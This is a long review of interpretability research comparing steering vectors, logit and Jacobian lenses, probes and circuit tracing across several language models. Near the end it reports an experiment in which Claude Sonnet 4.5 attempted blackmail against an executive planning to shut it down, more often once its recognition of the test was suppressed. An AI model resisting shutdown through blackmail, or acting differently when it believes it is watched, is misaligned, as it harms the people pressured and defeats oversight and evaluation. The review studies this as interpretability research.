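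The remaining case is first letters in the base Llama model, where the steering score is doubtful. It counts the right letter anywhere in up to three generated tokens, apparently ignoring case, so a model that repeated the word "apple" would pass. A similar problem may be inflating first-letter scores in general. The instruction-tuned Gemma scored 15 percent on this task with five worked examples in the prompt, but 74.8 percent on average with a vector made from such examples. The lens test used the letter without a space before it, although a model continuing a sentence would usually write the space and letter as one token.

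So the study gives good evidence that the logit lens misses information that a better decoder can find, but little evidence that there is any task where steering works and no decoder could find the answers.

### What the vectors do to later layers

The finding that the vectors themselves project to fragments of words is better supported. It held even for tasks where steering succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, and the share of top-ranked tokens that matched a correct answer averaged only 0.3 to 3.5 percent across the six models. The vectors for first letters were a partial exception, because about 82 percent of their top tokens in the base Llama model were single characters, though not the right letter for any particular word.

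The vectors also worked on prompts they didn't come from. When Nadaf took a capitals vector from one wording and used it on the others, average accuracy in the base Llama model fell only from 66.5 to 63.2 percent. For Spanish translation it fell from 83.3 to 65.6 percent. Moving a vector between styles of prompt, such as from a plain sentence to something like "capital(France) =", made no measurable difference. In Woodward's terms the relationship is fairly stable, but it depends on what the model can already do. Across tasks, accuracy without steering correlated with steering accuracy at 0.72 to 0.87. In the base Llama model, steering with the vector for spelling words backwards gave the right answer only 2.8 percent of the time.

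The effect of steering on the lens results differed sharply between models. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised how often the right color appeared in the lens's top ten from 1.2 percent to 91.8 percent. For the gaps in Llama and Gemma, it barely changed what the lens could read. Nadaf suggests that steering vectors in Mistral add information about the answer to the activations, while those in Llama and Gemma change how later layers process the activations, for instance by redirecting attention.

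This could be right, but the results don't divide neatly by model family. Capitals in the instruction-tuned Mistral improved by only 7.8 points on the lens. In the base Llama model, tasks that improved more on the lens also tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.84 across the twelve tasks. The color result may also be less specific than it looks, since a vector that made every color word more likely would put the right one in the top ten.

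### When readability predicts steering

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with some of the same tools. The study measures readability at each layer as the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct answer first. It then computes a steering direction

d = mean(h when the answer is the target word) − mean(h when it is another word),

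adds d to prompts with the other answer, and measures how much the probability of the target word rises.

To compare concepts fairly, Billa built sets of prompts that each had two possible answers, such as "Europe" or "Asia", and included similar numbers of prompts for each answer. Across 23 or 24 of these sets in each of five models, the rank correlation between peak readability and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Among less carefully matched concepts, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

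In Gemma-2-2B, peak readability for continents was 41.1 percent, and steering raised the target's probability by up to 19.8 points. Both numbers were zero for whether a thing is natural or artificial. Concepts that score zero on both measures account for part of the correlation between readability and steering. Among concepts with readability above 10 percent, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the three other models.

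Parity, or whether a number is even or odd, is an exception because it is readable but does not steer. Billa's full results for Gemma-2-2B list its readability as 26.5 percent, although the paper introduces parity as an unreadable concept with readability of 2 percent. The 26.5 percent figure is higher than the one for solids and liquids, which steered well, yet steering toward a parity answer raised its probability by only 0.6 points. The reason seems to be that the parity direction does not project to the right word. When Billa multiplied it by the output matrix, "odd" ranked 13,440th, whereas the target for continents ranked third.

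This fits a simple account of how steering works near the end of a network. If only the output step remains, and we leave aside rescaling, then

W(h + d) = Wh + Wd.

The vector adds a fixed amount, Wd, to the word scores, so it can favor the target only if it projects to the target.

The choice of layer mattered greatly. In Gemma-2-2B, the lens read none of five broader groups of facts in the first 16 of 26 layers. Steering prompts about London toward "Paris" did nothing at layer 13, but at layer 22 the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". A trained probe could tell target prompts from other prompts with over 93 percent accuracy at every layer, so the information was decodable even in early layers where steering had no effect.

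### Answers, tasks and layers

Billa advises researchers to expect negligible steering if readability peaks below 5 percent. The base Llama model is an exception to this rule on colors, where the lens had the right answer in its top ten only 2.4 percent of the time but steering reached 48 percent. However, the two studies steer with different kinds of vector. Billa's directions favor one answer, such as "Paris", whatever the prompt, while a function vector has to produce a different answer for each input.

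The two-number network has one vector of each kind. The vector (−4, 0) pushes toward "cold", while (0, 2) turns on the negation switch. If a researcher adds (−4, 0) before the layer that applies the switch, the answer from (2, −1) changes from "hot" to "cold" as intended, but the answer from (2, 1) changes from "cold" to "hot". If the researcher adds it after that layer, it pushes toward "cold" in both cases. Adding (0, 2) before that layer reverses the answer from (2, −1), but adding it afterward has no effect because the output matrix ignores s.

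We should therefore expect answer directions to work best in late layers, where the output matrix can decode them, and task directions to work best earlier, where it mostly can't. The layers reported in the two studies fit this expectation. Nadaf's best layer for the capitals vector averaged 6.5 of 32 in the base Llama model. The tasks that the lens could decode at all usually became decodable between layers 22 and 36.

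The studies also measure different things. Nadaf counts correct answers, while Billa measures the probability of a single word that is usually wrong for the prompt. Their prompts differ too. Billa's include "Paris is the capital of", where "France" is the natural next word. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, Billa's readability for geography peaked at 68.0 percent counting only the top word, compared with 5.6 percent for Nadaf's capitals counting the top ten. Nobody has yet settled the matter by testing both kinds of vector on the same prompts at every layer, though the experiment would take fairly little compute.

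### The counting model, layer by layer

The gap between control and readability can also reverse between layers of the same network. Huang and Chang's image model divides a picture into patches, gives each one a token, and produces its count of objects from an extra token called CLS. In early layers, copying an object's activation into an empty patch raised the count by one, as we would expect if the model were still processing each patch separately. In the middle layers, object tokens influenced the count, although probes read it poorly from them. In the final layers, probes read the count well from the object tokens, but those tokens had little influence on it.

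In the CLS token, by contrast, a linear probe could read the count with over 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still moving information from the object tokens into CLS at the middle layers, so a patched value would soon be out of date. If so, the failed patch shows only that the count in CLS is not yet enough to decide the answer, not that the model ignores it.

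The weak probe results for object tokens have a similar explanation. Each probe used only one token, while the network can combine many. If one token holds the count plus an unrelated number r, and another holds −r, the count can be recovered from their sum but not from either token alone. Further patching experiments suggest that single tokens held only part of the information. With a four-object image as the source and a one-object image as the target, patching the shared object raised the count from 1 to 2. Patching one of the missing objects as well raised it to 3, but no combination of up to three objects raised it to 4.

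The researchers tested only one network, trained on simple black shapes, and patched 20 pairs of images. They had only 750 images for training probes on 768-dimensional activations, so a better probe might have found more information in the middle layers.

### Which parts of a readable direction affect behavior

A probe can read a direction that influences behavior and still be misleading about which parts of that direction matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether each statement was true or false. Removing the whole direction at one layer flipped 18.1 percent of the answers, so the direction was causal.

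They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features, each with a direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that varies with the input. The probe's score is approximately the sum of fᵢ(w · dᵢ) over all the features, where w is the probe's direction. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, and also by how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both lists. They also trained a mask to pick out the features that contribute most to the probe's score, which depends on strength as well as alignment.

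| 16 features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the mask | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| High on both lists | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

Comparing the second and third rows, Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features a probe reads can differ from those that drive the model. That is true of features chosen by alignment, but how much a feature adds to the probe's score also depends on its strength. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 2 adds 0.6. The mask accounts for both. The researchers trained it only to reproduce the probe's score, without using the model's answers, yet the features it selected changed the most answers and shifted the probe's score the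 most. The experiment is therefore better evidence against choosing features by a probe's weights than against using what the probe detects.

Removing features also didn't make the model honest. In a run on 800 statements, removing the 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and 4 from "false" to "true". Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 percent. These features seem to push the model toward answering "true". The study covers one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder.

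### A direction nearly at right angles to the states it controls

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) steered the decision to use an external tool, such as a code interpreter or search engine. They had five models begin each step with a heading like "### Reasoning" or "### Code". Their steering vector is the average activation at the start of reasoning headings minus the average at the start of tool headings, so adding it should discourage tool use.

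On math problems, the vector reduced Llama-3.1-70B's tool calls from 3.53 to 0.82 per problem, while accuracy fell from 67.5 to 63.2 percent. In a smaller Llama model, a vector from the "###" format still prevented 63.9 percent of tool calls when the model had to request tools in a different format, so the vector does more than block the word "Code". The reverse transfer prevented only 15.5 percent, so the effect depends partly on the format.

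In Llama-3.1-70B, the activations at tool headings were nearly at right angles to the steering vector, but the choice of tool was still readable from them. A linear probe separated code headings from reasoning headings perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Steering along the probe's direction was less effective, leaving 1.235 tool calls per problem on a held-out set, compared with 0.235 for the difference of means.

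A right angle between a vector and an activation is little evidence about readability. Suppose activations are (100, −1) at tool headings and (100, 1) at reasoning headings. The difference of means is (0, 2), and its cosine with the tool activation is about −0.01, yet the sign of the second coordinate separates the two headings without error. Activations often have large components that are the same in every condition, which make almost any difference between conditions look small by comparison.

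In the other four models, activations at tool headings mostly pointed somewhat against the vector. Removing a negative component moves an activation the same way as adding the vector, so it should also reduce tool use. But removing the direction increased tool use in all five models, which is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues leave the question open, but point out that they measured the angles in unsteered runs, whereas each steered step changes the steps after it.

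### Features and beliefs

Sparse autoencoder features show a similar division between reading and steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering—If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish input features, which indicate what is in the text, from output features, which clearly affect what the model writes. Nadaf reports that they found the two properties rarely occur together in one feature. Nadaf also cites work by She and colleagues in which a property became decodable during training before researchers could steer it. A feature that detects a topic early in the network may affect the output only through later features, so these results don't show that a model's representation of its input is separate from the computation that produces its output.

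Truth directions seem to do better on both steering and decoding. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief by training probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behavior, which they count as evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. The directions were consistent across subjects when the training data were diverse, which meets a fairly weak form of the uniformity requirement. Results were particularly encouraging for single heads.

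This is a counterexample to the idea that success at reading and success at control generally don't go together. But Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion requires more than an effect on behavior. Changing a model's answers about truth with a steering vector doesn't show that the model normally uses that state to answer.

| Study | Design | Finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Function vectors and three decoders on 12 tasks in 6 models | Steering succeeded in 10 cases that the logit lens could not read; a nonlinear probe closed 5 | The tests behind the other 5 gaps could easily miss content or overstate steering |
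| Billa | Logit lens and answer directions on up to 24 matched concepts in 5 models | Readable concepts usually steer better | Covers single-word answers; the correlation is weaker in two models once unreadable concepts are excluded |
| Huang and Chang | Probes and patching at each layer of an image model | Influence and readability peak at different layers | One model; each probe sees only one token |
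| Tiwari and colleagues | Removal of parts of a truth direction | The parts most aligned with the probe have weak effects on answers | One model and layer; alignment ignores how active a part is |
| Chen and colleagues | Steering and angles at tool headings in 5 models | The best direction for decoding is not the best for control | The comparison with a probe covers one model; the effect of removal is unexplained |
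| Arad and colleagues | Separate scores for input and output features | Few features score highly on both | Applies to single features, not to groups that work together |
| Mendozza and Søgaard | Four criteria for belief, tested with probes and steering | Truth directions are accurate and affect behavior | An effect on behavior does not show that the model uses the state as a belief |

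## The Jacobian lens, a readout defined by causal effect

A probe can find a direction that has no effect on the model's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which chooses directions by their causal effect. The Anthropic researchers, working mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, find the direction that most raises the score of each word in the vocabulary, then use those directions to read activations. If the lens works as intended, anything it reads should also be able to change what the model writes.

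### From derivatives to words

Suppose we nudge an activation h slightly at one layer and token position. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final-layer state at that position and at later ones. For a small nudge δ, the change in a later state is approximately its Jacobian times δ. The Jacobian varies with the prompt and the positions, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over the positions in a thousand prompts:

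J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(chosen layer, position t), for t′ ≥ t.

They then use J in place of all the layers it skips and apply the output matrix:

scores = W · norm(Jh),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before the output. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged. Like the tuned lens, J can correct for changes of format between layers.

Each token also gets a *lens vector*. If w is the token's row in W, then on average, and leaving aside the rescaling, a nudge δ changes the token's score by

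w · Jδ = v · δ, where v = Jᵀw.

A nudge along v raises the score more than any other nudge of the same length, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also derives. For an activation h, the lens gives the token a score of v · h, again before rescaling, so we can use the same vector to read the token from an activation and to steer the model toward it.

The Jacobian lens also avoids a difficulty with Harding's test for use, which requires probes to stand in for the model's later layers. The lens instead uses an averaged linear approximation of the later layers themselves.

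Because the Jacobian lens includes later positions in its average, it counts effects on words beyond the next one. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models look up what they know about Jordan at the token "Jordan", where "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A nudge toward basketball at that token can still make the word more likely a few tokens later.

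Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. In one, the answer is "red" and the intermediate step is Mars. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens shows "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network, which is too early to be useful here. Across six kinds of prompt, the Jacobian lens was the best of the three at recovering known intermediate steps. Through most of the network, it was the worst at predicting the model's next word.

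Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the averaging favors directions whose effects are both large and consistent across contexts and later positions. Suppose a nudge along p raises the score of "Paris" by 2 in every context, while a nudge along q raises it by 10 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 10 in the rest. The average effects are 2 and 0, so the lens vector for "Paris" points along p and has no component along q.

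The Jacobian lens suits researchers who want representations the model could put into words in many situations. But it can miss directions whose strong effects depend on context. It would also miss the negation switch in the two-number network, because the switch's derivative is zero almost everywhere.

### A readable part and a remainder

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so some combination of lens vectors can usually produce any activation. To separate what the lens can read from what it can't, Gurnee and colleagues allow only combinations of a few lens vectors with no negative coefficients. The closest such combination to an activation is its readable part, which they call the J-space component, and the rest of the activation is the remainder.

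The split between the readable part and the remainder depends on how many lens vectors Gurnee and colleagues allow. Suppose there are two lens vectors, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 1). With one vector allowed, the readable part is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). With two allowed, 2.25 times the first plus 1.25 times the second gives exactly (3, 1), leaving no remainder. Gurnee and colleagues call the limit somewhat arbitrary and usually set it at 25 or below, because by their measure about 25 lens vectors were active at once.

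In their first comparison, they made a vector for each of many concepts by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept, then subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The readable part, which could use at most 16 lens vectors, typically held only 6 to 7 percent of a concept vector's variance. They then told the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and name it. Just before the model named the item, they swapped it for another from the same category, using either the readable parts of the two concept vectors or the remainders. A swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's top five outputs.

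The second comparison used questions with an unstated step, like "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. When the researchers swapped the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. For 90 such questions, they also built a vector for the unstated step without the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the same step through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the steps. The readable part of these vectors typically held 10 to 15 percent of the variance.

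| Test | Lens vectors alone (%) | Readable part (%) | Remainder (%) | Remainder, with readable coordinates held fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item: the new item reaches the top five | 88 | 59 | 5 | 0 |
| Two-step question: the answer changes to match the new step | 60 | 61 | 28 | 6 |

In the naming test, the researchers rescaled every change to the same size. The readable part, with 6 to 7 percent of the variance, is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect this part has at its natural size.

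The last column tests how the remainder has its effect. Later layers might compute the concept from the remainder and write it back in readable form, so the researchers held the relevant readable coordinates at their original values in every layer. The remainder then changed only 6 percent of the two-step answers, which suggests that most of its effect passes through the readable part. But holding those coordinates fixed also keeps the original step in place, so the remainder fits one concept while the readable part fits another. The model's answer usually follows the readable part. This test doesn't show what the remainder would do if the readable part supported neither concept.

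### Is the result built into the lens?

Gurnee and colleagues choose lens vectors for their effect on words, so it isn't surprising that these vectors control words. The remainder is at right angles, or nearly so, to the lens vectors used in the readable part. If the remainder r is at right angles to a lens vector v, then v · r = 0, and adding a little of r has no average effect on the score of v's word. The remainder should therefore be bad at making the model name the concept it came from, and the 5 percent in the naming test is close to what the definition implies. The definition doesn't guarantee this result, because the swaps are large and the averages may not hold in a given prompt. Still, the contrast between 59 and 5 percent is weak evidence that the readable part has a special role in the model itself.

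The two-step questions are harder to explain this way. The lens vector for "ant" comes from effects on the word "ant", but the model writes "6". The vector might also contain a little of "6", so Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If the animal swap worked by introducing the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. At the median, the animal swap took effect about 17 percent earlier than the answer swap.

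An arithmetic experiment is even stronger evidence against the objection. To solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model computes 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the top answer to 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). Each time, the model applied the remaining steps to the inserted number. A vector that only pushed toward a particular word could not produce both answers, because the inserted number was the same.

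One swap can also have the right effect on several questions. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. This resembles the test suggested earlier for the capitals vector, except that the researchers changed the country instead of the task. Swaps were unreliable across the full set of concepts they tried. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 swaps, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries and none of 48 for number words.

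In another experiment, the researchers changed the intermediate results in the arithmetic problem without using the lens. They averaged activations over problems with a given intermediate value and added the difference between two such averages. In Claude Opus 4.5, changing 21 worked at about 71 percent of the network's depth, and changing 42 worked at about 79 percent. The lens had shown each number at the same depth where changing it worked.

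By comparison, the evidence from the 90 two-step questions is only partly circular. The researchers found the vectors without the lens but used the lens to divide them.

### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

The lens can show a concept that plays no part in the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight short passages and asked different questions about each. For a passage in Spanish, they swapped the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at every token of the question. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, and when asked for the country's currency before the euro, it answered the franc instead of the peseta.

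But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish despite the swap. It also still detected an inserted French sentence. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks, so a researcher could not have told from the readout which tasks depended on it. The lens measures a word's typical causal role across many contexts, and the word may not play that role in any particular one.

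The swap didn't change the passage, so the model could have continued in Spanish by copying the language of the earlier tokens, without using the label. But the model could also have answered the direct question from the passage, and its answer followed the swap instead.

The opposite failure appeared when the model had to break lines of text at a consistent width. This requires tracking how many characters are in the current line, and earlier work had found such a count inside the model. On eleven passages, the lens almost never showed a number while the model continued the text. In one passage, swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break.

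When the researchers instead asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model evidently has the count in all three tasks, but the lens shows it only when a question calls for it. Eight and eleven passages are small samples, but a broader test points the same way. Removing the ten most active lens vectors at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions or sentiment classification.

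*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) describes a case where the remainder alone seems to determine what the model does. The study tested how language models respond when a tool or a user suggests an answer. For example, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when it is 127. Models often adopted a suggested answer even though they correctly rejected it when asked to check it. In Llama, the readable part contained what the model would say about the suggestion, but none of the state that determined whether the model adopted it. The researchers found a similar separation in Qwen.

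The lens can also show the right concepts without showing how they relate. We can't tell from a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" which of these has which. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether models use lens directions to assign roles to the things they describe. Interventions along the directions had no effect on how the models assigned roles, but in two of the three models, steering along the same directions did shift what the model said about roles. We should worry about this result with a lens based on words, because the steering alone would have looked like evidence that the directions carry the roles.

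### An outside replication

Anthropic invited several researchers to comment on the paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One of the researchers was Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He also built a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, averaging over 25 prompts instead of a thousand.

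Nanda finds the case for a kind of working memory in these models compelling, and gives the most weight to the experiments that change intermediate steps. Nanda's own results on Qwen were more mixed:

| Experiment on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated |
| Recognizing a misspelled word | Replicated |
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
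| Multi-step facts | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda suggests the last two failures may be due to experimental error or to Qwen being a weaker model. The result for multi-step facts matters more for the circularity objection. If swapping Paris works better than swapping France, the France vector may be working only because it resembles the Paris vector. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with steps and answers that are closely related in this way. That may well be right, but it means the evidence from timing and arithmetic so far comes from Claude models.

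Nanda also expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there. These errors should matter more for interventions than for reading, since a swap adds whatever noise the lens vector contains. Nanda therefore recommends the lens mainly for generating hypotheses about a model's behavior, and is less confident about using it to confirm them.

Another of Nanda's doubts concerns experiments in which the model writes a long response. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for words like "fake" and "fictional", the share of responses in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. They take this as evidence that recognizing the test had been keeping the model from attempting blackmail. But the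 model may still have recognized the test and only been stopped from writing that it was one, which may have changed how the rest of the response went. The experiment can't tell us which of these happened.

A swap can also fail because of the layer at which it is made. In *MicroLens* (2026), swapping one word for another worked only after the lens could read both words and before later tokens had copied the information they needed. When the model had to give the opposite of "undue", swapping in "rural" made it answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. For another pair of words, no layer worked, because the lens could not read one of them until after the later tokens had used it. A failed swap may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong layer, or that no layer would have worked.

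### Concepts without a token

The lens has one vector for each token, so it can identify only concepts that have a single-token name. In the blackmail experiment, "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. A concept with no short name may not appear at all. This limit could also explain why swaps of number words failed, although the model may instead handle small numbers in a way that the lens can't read.

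The vocabulary therefore affects what researchers find. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed such tokens in the lens when Qwen processed puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognize a pun. Nanda suspects that other models have similar representations, but a lens built on a vocabulary without these phrases could not label them.

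Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this restriction with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages leading up to the word, averaged the activations just before the word, and adjusted that average for the ways activations normally vary. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with these vectors changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which they couldn't do with the Jacobian lens vectors for the first token of each name. On two-step questions whose unstated step was several tokens long, the template lens kept working while the Jacobian lens got much worse.

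However, the template lens loses part of the original's appeal because it finds activations that come before a word rather than activations that cause it. It therefore has some of the tuned lens's tendency to skip to the answer.

Neither version helps much with early layers. In Claude models, Jacobian lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or the lens fails to read such content. On average, Nadaf's capitals vector worked best within that range. If Llama resembles Claude in this respect, we should expect the Jacobian lens to show little in the vector, whether or not the vector has content.

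## What tracing the mechanism adds

When no readout of a direction gives readable content, researchers can still investigate which parts of the model write to it, which parts read it, and under what conditions. In the two-number network, no word corresponds to the negation switch, but we can explain the switch fully because we know the rule that uses it. Researchers don't start out knowing a language model's rules, so they have to trace effects from one component to the next, and they need a way to tell how much of the mechanism they have found.

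### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three tests that later work has built on. They studied how GPT-2 Small does the names task that Makelov and colleagues later used. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is responsible for some behavior. To find one, the researchers worked backward from the output. At each step, they replaced what one attention head sends to a later component with what it sends on a prompt with three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell. Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads and works in three main steps:

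1. **Duplicate detectors**, at the second "John", register that this name has appeared before and where.
2. **Inhibition heads**, at the last word, pass this on to the name movers, which then attend less to "John".
3. **Name movers** attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The duplicate detectors mostly send the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself. Replacing their outputs with those they would produce for a different position reduced the model's preference at least 88 percent as much as altering the inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 percent of that effect. We wouldn't expect the output matrix to turn a position into a sensible word, but the signal is easy to understand once we know that later heads use it to determine where not to attend.

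The three tests compare the circuit C with the whole model M. F is the average gap between the right name's score and the wrong name's score, and it is 3.56 for the whole model. The researchers ran the circuit alone by setting every other head to its average output on the three-name prompts.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(M) and F(C) are close | They differ by 0.46, or 13 percent of 3.56 |
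| Completeness | F(M without K) and F(C without K) are close for every set K of the circuit's parts | For the worst K found, they differ by 3.09 |
| Minimality | For each part, there is a set K of other parts such that removing the part after K changes F | Every head changes F by at least 1 percent of 3.56 |

Completeness matters because a model may have redundant parts. Suppose either of two routes, p and q, is enough to produce a behavior. A circuit with only p is perfectly faithful. But if we remove p from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still works, which shows that the circuit is missing a route. In a circuit with both routes, p looks unnecessary until we remove q, so the minimality test lets us remove other parts before testing p.

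When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers in GPT-2, the score gap fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A smaller circuit without them differed from the whole model by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete account. The full circuit also seemed complete until the researchers searched for the sets K that would do the most damage. With 26 heads there are about 67 million sets to try, so worse ones may exist.

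The researchers also used the circuit to find a way to confuse the model. If the duplicate detectors matter, repeating Mary's name as well should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. They also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

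Later work has criticized the tests. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that a circuit's score depends on what replaces the parts left out of it. If one of those parts has the same nonzero output on every prompt, setting that output to zero can ruin the circuit's score, while replacing it with the part's output from another prompt changes nothing.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines removing parts from a working run with restoring them in a broken one. Like adding and removing a refusal direction, these two experiments can give different results about whether a part matters, so a search that uses only one will miss some parts.

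A circuit may also fit only the sentences that researchers used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found automatically in GPT-2 from two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on three-person ones, where a perfect score is 1. But circuits found from three-person sentences scored −0.85 on three-person sentences, so the failure may come mainly from the search method.

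### Counting characters

The Jacobian lens almost never showed a number while a Claude model was breaking lines at a fixed width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in 2025, worked out how an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does this task. Suppose the lines are 50 characters wide, the current one has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word and the space before it don't fit, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to compute the character count.

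Attention heads in the first two layers write the count. A typical head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is roughly the number of tokens times their average length, about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. The heads' outputs add up to an accurate count, although no single head is accurate.

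The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a curve that twists through six dimensions. The curve keeps the 150 values distinguishable without the large activations that a straight line would need. It can also be rotated, which the next step requires.

An attention head determines where to attend by taking inner products between a vector from the current token and vectors from earlier tokens. The newline tokens encode the line width on a curve similar to the one for the count. Heads that the researchers call boundary heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the inner product is largest when the count is slightly below the width.

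A circle shows why this works. Put count i at an angle of 6i degrees and width k at 6k degrees, with both vectors of length 1. Their inner product is cos(6(i − k)), which is largest when i = k and the line is already full. Rotating the count by 48 degrees changes this to

cos(6(i + 8 − k)),

which is largest when eight characters remain. With a width of 50, the inner product is 1 at a count of 42 and 0.67 at 50. If the model instead stored both numbers on a straight line, the product would be 50i, which just keeps growing.

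One such head alone could not distinguish some distances, such as 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets. In late layers, it represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

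The researchers tested the count by intervention. At the last two tokens and in three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another:

h′ = h − μ(42) + μ(c).

Doing this within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Deleting the subspace did much more harm where the next token was a newline than elsewhere.

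The researchers also used the mechanism to design an input that should disrupt it. The characters "@@" mark positions in records of code changes, and some of the counting heads attend to them as if they were newlines. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text disrupted the line break, as predicted. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect. The ones with large effects mostly came from code, and many of these also disrupted the counting heads' attention. Neither a readout of the count nor a vector that changed it would have led the researchers to this experiment.

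A linear probe predicts the count very accurately (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), but that result alone would suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues had begun with probing and patching and made little progress, partly because they trained probes for the wrong quantities. By tracing the computation, they learned which quantities to decode and where. This is a good reason to trace a mechanism even when the final test will use a probe.

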